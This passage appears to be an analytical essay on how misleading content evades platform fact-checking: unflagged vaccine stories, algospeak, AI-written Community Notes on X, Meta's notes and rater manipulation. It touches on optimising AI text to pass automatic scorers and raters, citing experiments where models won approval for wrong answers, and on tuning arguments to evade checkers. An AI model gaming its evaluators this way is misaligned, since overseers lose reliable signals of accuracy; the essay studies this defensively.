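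Flagged links had few views partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people. Without fact-checking, flagged falsehoods might therefore have done much more damage than they did. The data also covered only links, and the ratio could be quite different for false claims in videos, photographs and plain text posts.

The unflagged group could also include fair reports of real side effects, since a story belonged to it if its headline implied that the vaccine might be harmful. The researchers' exploratory estimate that 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without these stories is even rougher. A drop of 2.3 percentage points in vaccination intentions among 233 million users is about 5.4 million people, so the 3 million figure presumably allows for people who don't act on their intentions.

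Even if the ratio were ten times too high, unflagged stories would still have done more than four times as much harm as flagged ones. This is the best evidence from a platform that accurate but suggestive content can matter more than outright falsehood. It is not evidence of skilled evasion, because nobody had to disguise the headline for it to reach its audience, and the newspaper was probably trying to attract readers rather than reduce vaccinations. The fact-checkers were also people, not automated systems.

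### Accurate news in support of misleading stories

People who want to mislead can use news articles with true headlines, such as the Washington Post's "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". Suppose that 90,000 people in a town of 100,000 are vaccinated, and that the disease kills 1 in 10,000 vaccinated people and 6 in 10,000 unvaccinated people. Nine vaccinated people and six unvaccinated people die. The vaccinated make up 60% of the deaths, although their risk is one-sixth that of the unvaccinated.

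*Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2025) uses this headline to explain a pattern found on Twitter, now X. The researchers studied news links shared between May 2018 and November 2021 by a panel of US users matched to voter records. They looked for mainstream articles that the same people shared alongside articles from sites known for regularly publishing falsehoods, and compared them with articles from the same mainstream outlets that didn't have this overlap.

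Software then reduced the sentences in each article to short phrases about who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". Goel and colleagues counted the phrases that also recurred on the unreliable sites or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rated false. The articles shared alongside unreliable news contained an average of 0.94 such phrases, compared with 0.58 in the others. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of 18 versions of the test. After they adjusted for the political leanings of each article's audience, the odds of containing such a phrase were still about 1.24 times as high for articles shared alongside unreliable news as for the others.

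The phrases are a crude measure of misleading content. For example, the software assigned "russian hack dnc", which refers to the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee, both to a sentence reporting that Russians stole the emails and to one about what would follow if they hadn't. An article that debunks a false story could also contain that story's phrases. Part of the difference may also reflect the topics that people who share unreliable news care about.

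In one case study, The Hill published the headline "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant" above an article that encouraged further vaccination. Some users shared the headline with comments hostile to vaccines. Others revived old reports of vaccine failures to make a point about current events. Both tactics change only the context in which an article appears, so a checker that examined only the article would miss the misleading use. Goel and colleagues infer that some users do this strategically. That is plausible, but sharing records can't show whether a user is acting strategically or sincerely believes the misleading story.

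### Coded vocabulary

Users also alter spellings and substitute other words or symbols to get past automatic moderation, a practice often called *algospeak*. They often do this without meaning to deceive readers. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who disguise words such as "lesbian" or "dead" because they fear the platform will suppress ordinary posts containing them. Disguised spelling is therefore weak evidence that a post is harmful, and a filter that relied heavily on it would penalize users who were trying to keep ordinary posts from being suppressed.

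When platforms ban coded terms, users tend to invent new ones. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this cycle in material that promotes eating disorders, where some of the meaning then moves into images and sounds that a text filter can't read. The codes change quickly, so a detector trained on last year's examples may miss this year's.

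Heavy coding also makes a message harder for its audience to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this trade-off with 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation in English, coded at five levels of intensity. As the coding became heavier, seven language models became worse at both detecting the misinformation and understanding the altered terms. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't establish at what level real readers would stop understanding the message. But the trade-off probably limits coded vocabulary as a tool for mass persuasion, because the people a persuader most needs to reach don't know the code.

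It is also hard to tell whether a post survived because its message was coded. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) followed far-right TikTok videos linked by shared sounds. Very few of the hateful videos disappeared, even when the hate was explicit in the audio or text. Disguise cannot explain why the explicit videos stayed up, and the study points instead to TikTok's reliance on user reports. Most of the videos also drew little engagement. Counting surviving posts would therefore overstate both how well the disguise worked and how much influence it gave the posts.

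### AI fact-checkers on X

The largest automated fact-checking operation on a platform is now probably the one inside Community Notes, X's system of volunteer-written corrections, which other volunteers rate. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula at its core, which predicts the rating that a user will give a note:

predicted rating = μ + a + b + (u × v)

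Here μ is the average rating, a is the user's general tendency to approve of notes, and b is the note's quality score. The numbers u and v represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for that support and b stays low. If people who usually disagree like it, b rises, and X shows the note publicly once b passes about 0.40.

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write Community Notes, though people still rate them. That November, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight AI accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the visible notes each day. By early May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3%, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design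 for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that X's own program, the Community Writer, alone wrote 52% in June. They also describe the program in detail.

Coverage is still low. The largest feed available to AI writers contained about 683,000 posts over four weeks in June. The Community Writer put visible notes on roughly 3,600 posts in that time, or about 0.5% as many. Most of the posts in the feed may not have needed a note, but how posts enter the feed matters more for evasion. X adds a post when users request a note or show doubt in another way, such as by asking its chatbot "@grok is this true?", so a misleading post that arouses no suspicion does not reach the AI writers.

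Notes also arrive late. Half of the posts in the largest feed were more than three hours old when they entered it, although a tenth arrived within nine minutes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which analyses data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that an AI note then took a median of six hours to receive a verdict. A typical visible note might appear about nine hours after the post, when many people will already have seen it. Notes do help once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached.

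Most notes never reach that stage. The table shows the percentage of notes in R Street Institute's data that had each outcome. A few notes had no recorded status.

| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Still waiting for enough ratings or agreement | 71.5 | 79.5 |

### Helpful notes and accurate notes

These outcomes measure whether raters found a note helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it was true. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a careful independent test. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker's program published 1,614 AI notes on X, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. This advantage was smaller among raters closer to either political extreme,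 and it shrank faster on the right.

X showed 13% of the AI-written notes and 18% of the human-written ones. Human writers can start as soon as they see a post, so their notes usually came first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average quality score (0.21 against 0.18).

Raters can check sources, and the requirement for agreement across political lines filters out a lot of slanted writing. The filter worked in the errors CJR describes. One AI draft denied that Donald Trump was still president, and raters rejected it. Another wrongly claimed that a video of a large protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. The draft discredited an accurate report, as a saboteur would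 want to do, though nobody appears to have planned it.

Approval may also be a less reliable standard when a program is optimised to win it. X trained one of the Community Writer's two language models on data about which notes people had found helpful. The program drafts up to three notes with each model, picks the one with the highest score from an automatic scorer, and rejects drafts that other models predict will fail. After publication, it deletes notes that are getting poor ratings. This is a sensible way to save volunteers' time, but it is also the same kind of optimisation that led the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment to win approval for wrong answers. I know of no reason to think X's notes have become misleading in this way, but a rising approval rate couldn't rule it out.

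AI notes address missing context, which most claim-level checkers ignore. AI writers labeled 80% of the posts they annotated as missing context, compared with 60% for human writers. But R Street Institute also found that AI writers struggle when a post makes its point through irony, rhetoric or an implied argument. One AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. For half of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, raters gave the reason that no note was needed.

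Researchers have also examined whether dishonest raters could manipulate Community Notes. Selvam and colleagues calculated from past data that coordinated accounts could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could keep notes with a particular slant from appearing. Neither result comes from a real attack. Selvam's calculation covers only the core formula, and X has since added defences.

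### Meta, chatbots and human fact-checkers

Meta ended its partnerships with US fact-checking organisations in 2025 and introduced its own community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, gives the company's figures after a year and a half: more than 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes (about one for every 28 contributors), and more than 200 million people in the US who saw a note in July 2026. The audience figure does not measure how many misleading posts had no note.

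*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) gives a more useful measure. Notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026) identifies the fact-checker as the news agency AFP. A sample from one organisation may not represent Instagram as a whole, and volunteers may have covered posts that AFP ignored. Even so, the notes missed nearly all of the posts in this sample, which professionals had already found to be false.

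In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The public can't yet see the notes, and professional fact-checking continues there during the test (Loupia, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, 2026). Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context, but its Oversight Board has asked it to keep professional fact-checkers as well (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026).

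The choice also affects automated checkers, because they rely on the work of professional fact-checkers. R Street Institute lists Reuters, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among the sources that AI notes cite most. Human fact-checkers, such as those at Full Fact, in turn use software to find claims worth investigating. If Meta withdraws its funding from professional fact-checking, AI note writers on other platforms may find fewer published verdicts to cite.

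Chatbots now also check claims, but only when a user asks. Grok did fairly well in a laboratory test with web search, but volunteers had already addressed the test claims in notes. A post that is only a few minutes old is harder to check. The answer also depends on what the user asks. Someone who asks whether a doctor really died two weeks after a vaccination may get a correct "yes" and come away more misled about whether the vaccine caused the death.

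### Why nobody may have noticed

None of these platform studies documents an AI-written argument that someone tuned to pass a fact-checker or fallacy detector. The attacks that Liu and colleagues survey come from research. The nearest documented case is the Community Writer, whose developers openly optimise its text to score well with automatic scorers and human raters. Their aim is to correct misleading posts, but someone with other aims could use a similar method.

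The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has tuned arguments to evade a checker. The checker doesn't flag an argument that has been tuned successfully, so investigators lose their usual starting point. If the argument contains only true statements, a fact-checker who reads it may find nothing to debunk. A suspicious investigator would have to show that an AI wrote the text and that someone revised it against a checker. The finished text seldom proves either, because the evidence is in discarded drafts and query records.

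A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how little silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose you think it equally likely that such a campaign exists and that none does, and that if one existed there would be a 10% chance of somebody identifying it and publishing the evidence. After hearing of no case, the probability that a campaign exists is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

The probability has fallen by only three points. If investigators found 90% of such campaigns, the same lack of reports would lower it to about 9%, but nothing suggests that they find anywhere near that many.

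Another explanation for the lack of reported cases is that tuning an argument takes effort, which is worthwhile only if a checker would otherwise have caught the argument. Facebook's fact-checkers flagged links that accounted for 0.3% of vaccine views, and Instagram's notes reached 3% of the posts AFP had debunked. At that level of coverage, a persuader can usually get past the checkers without tuning the argument.
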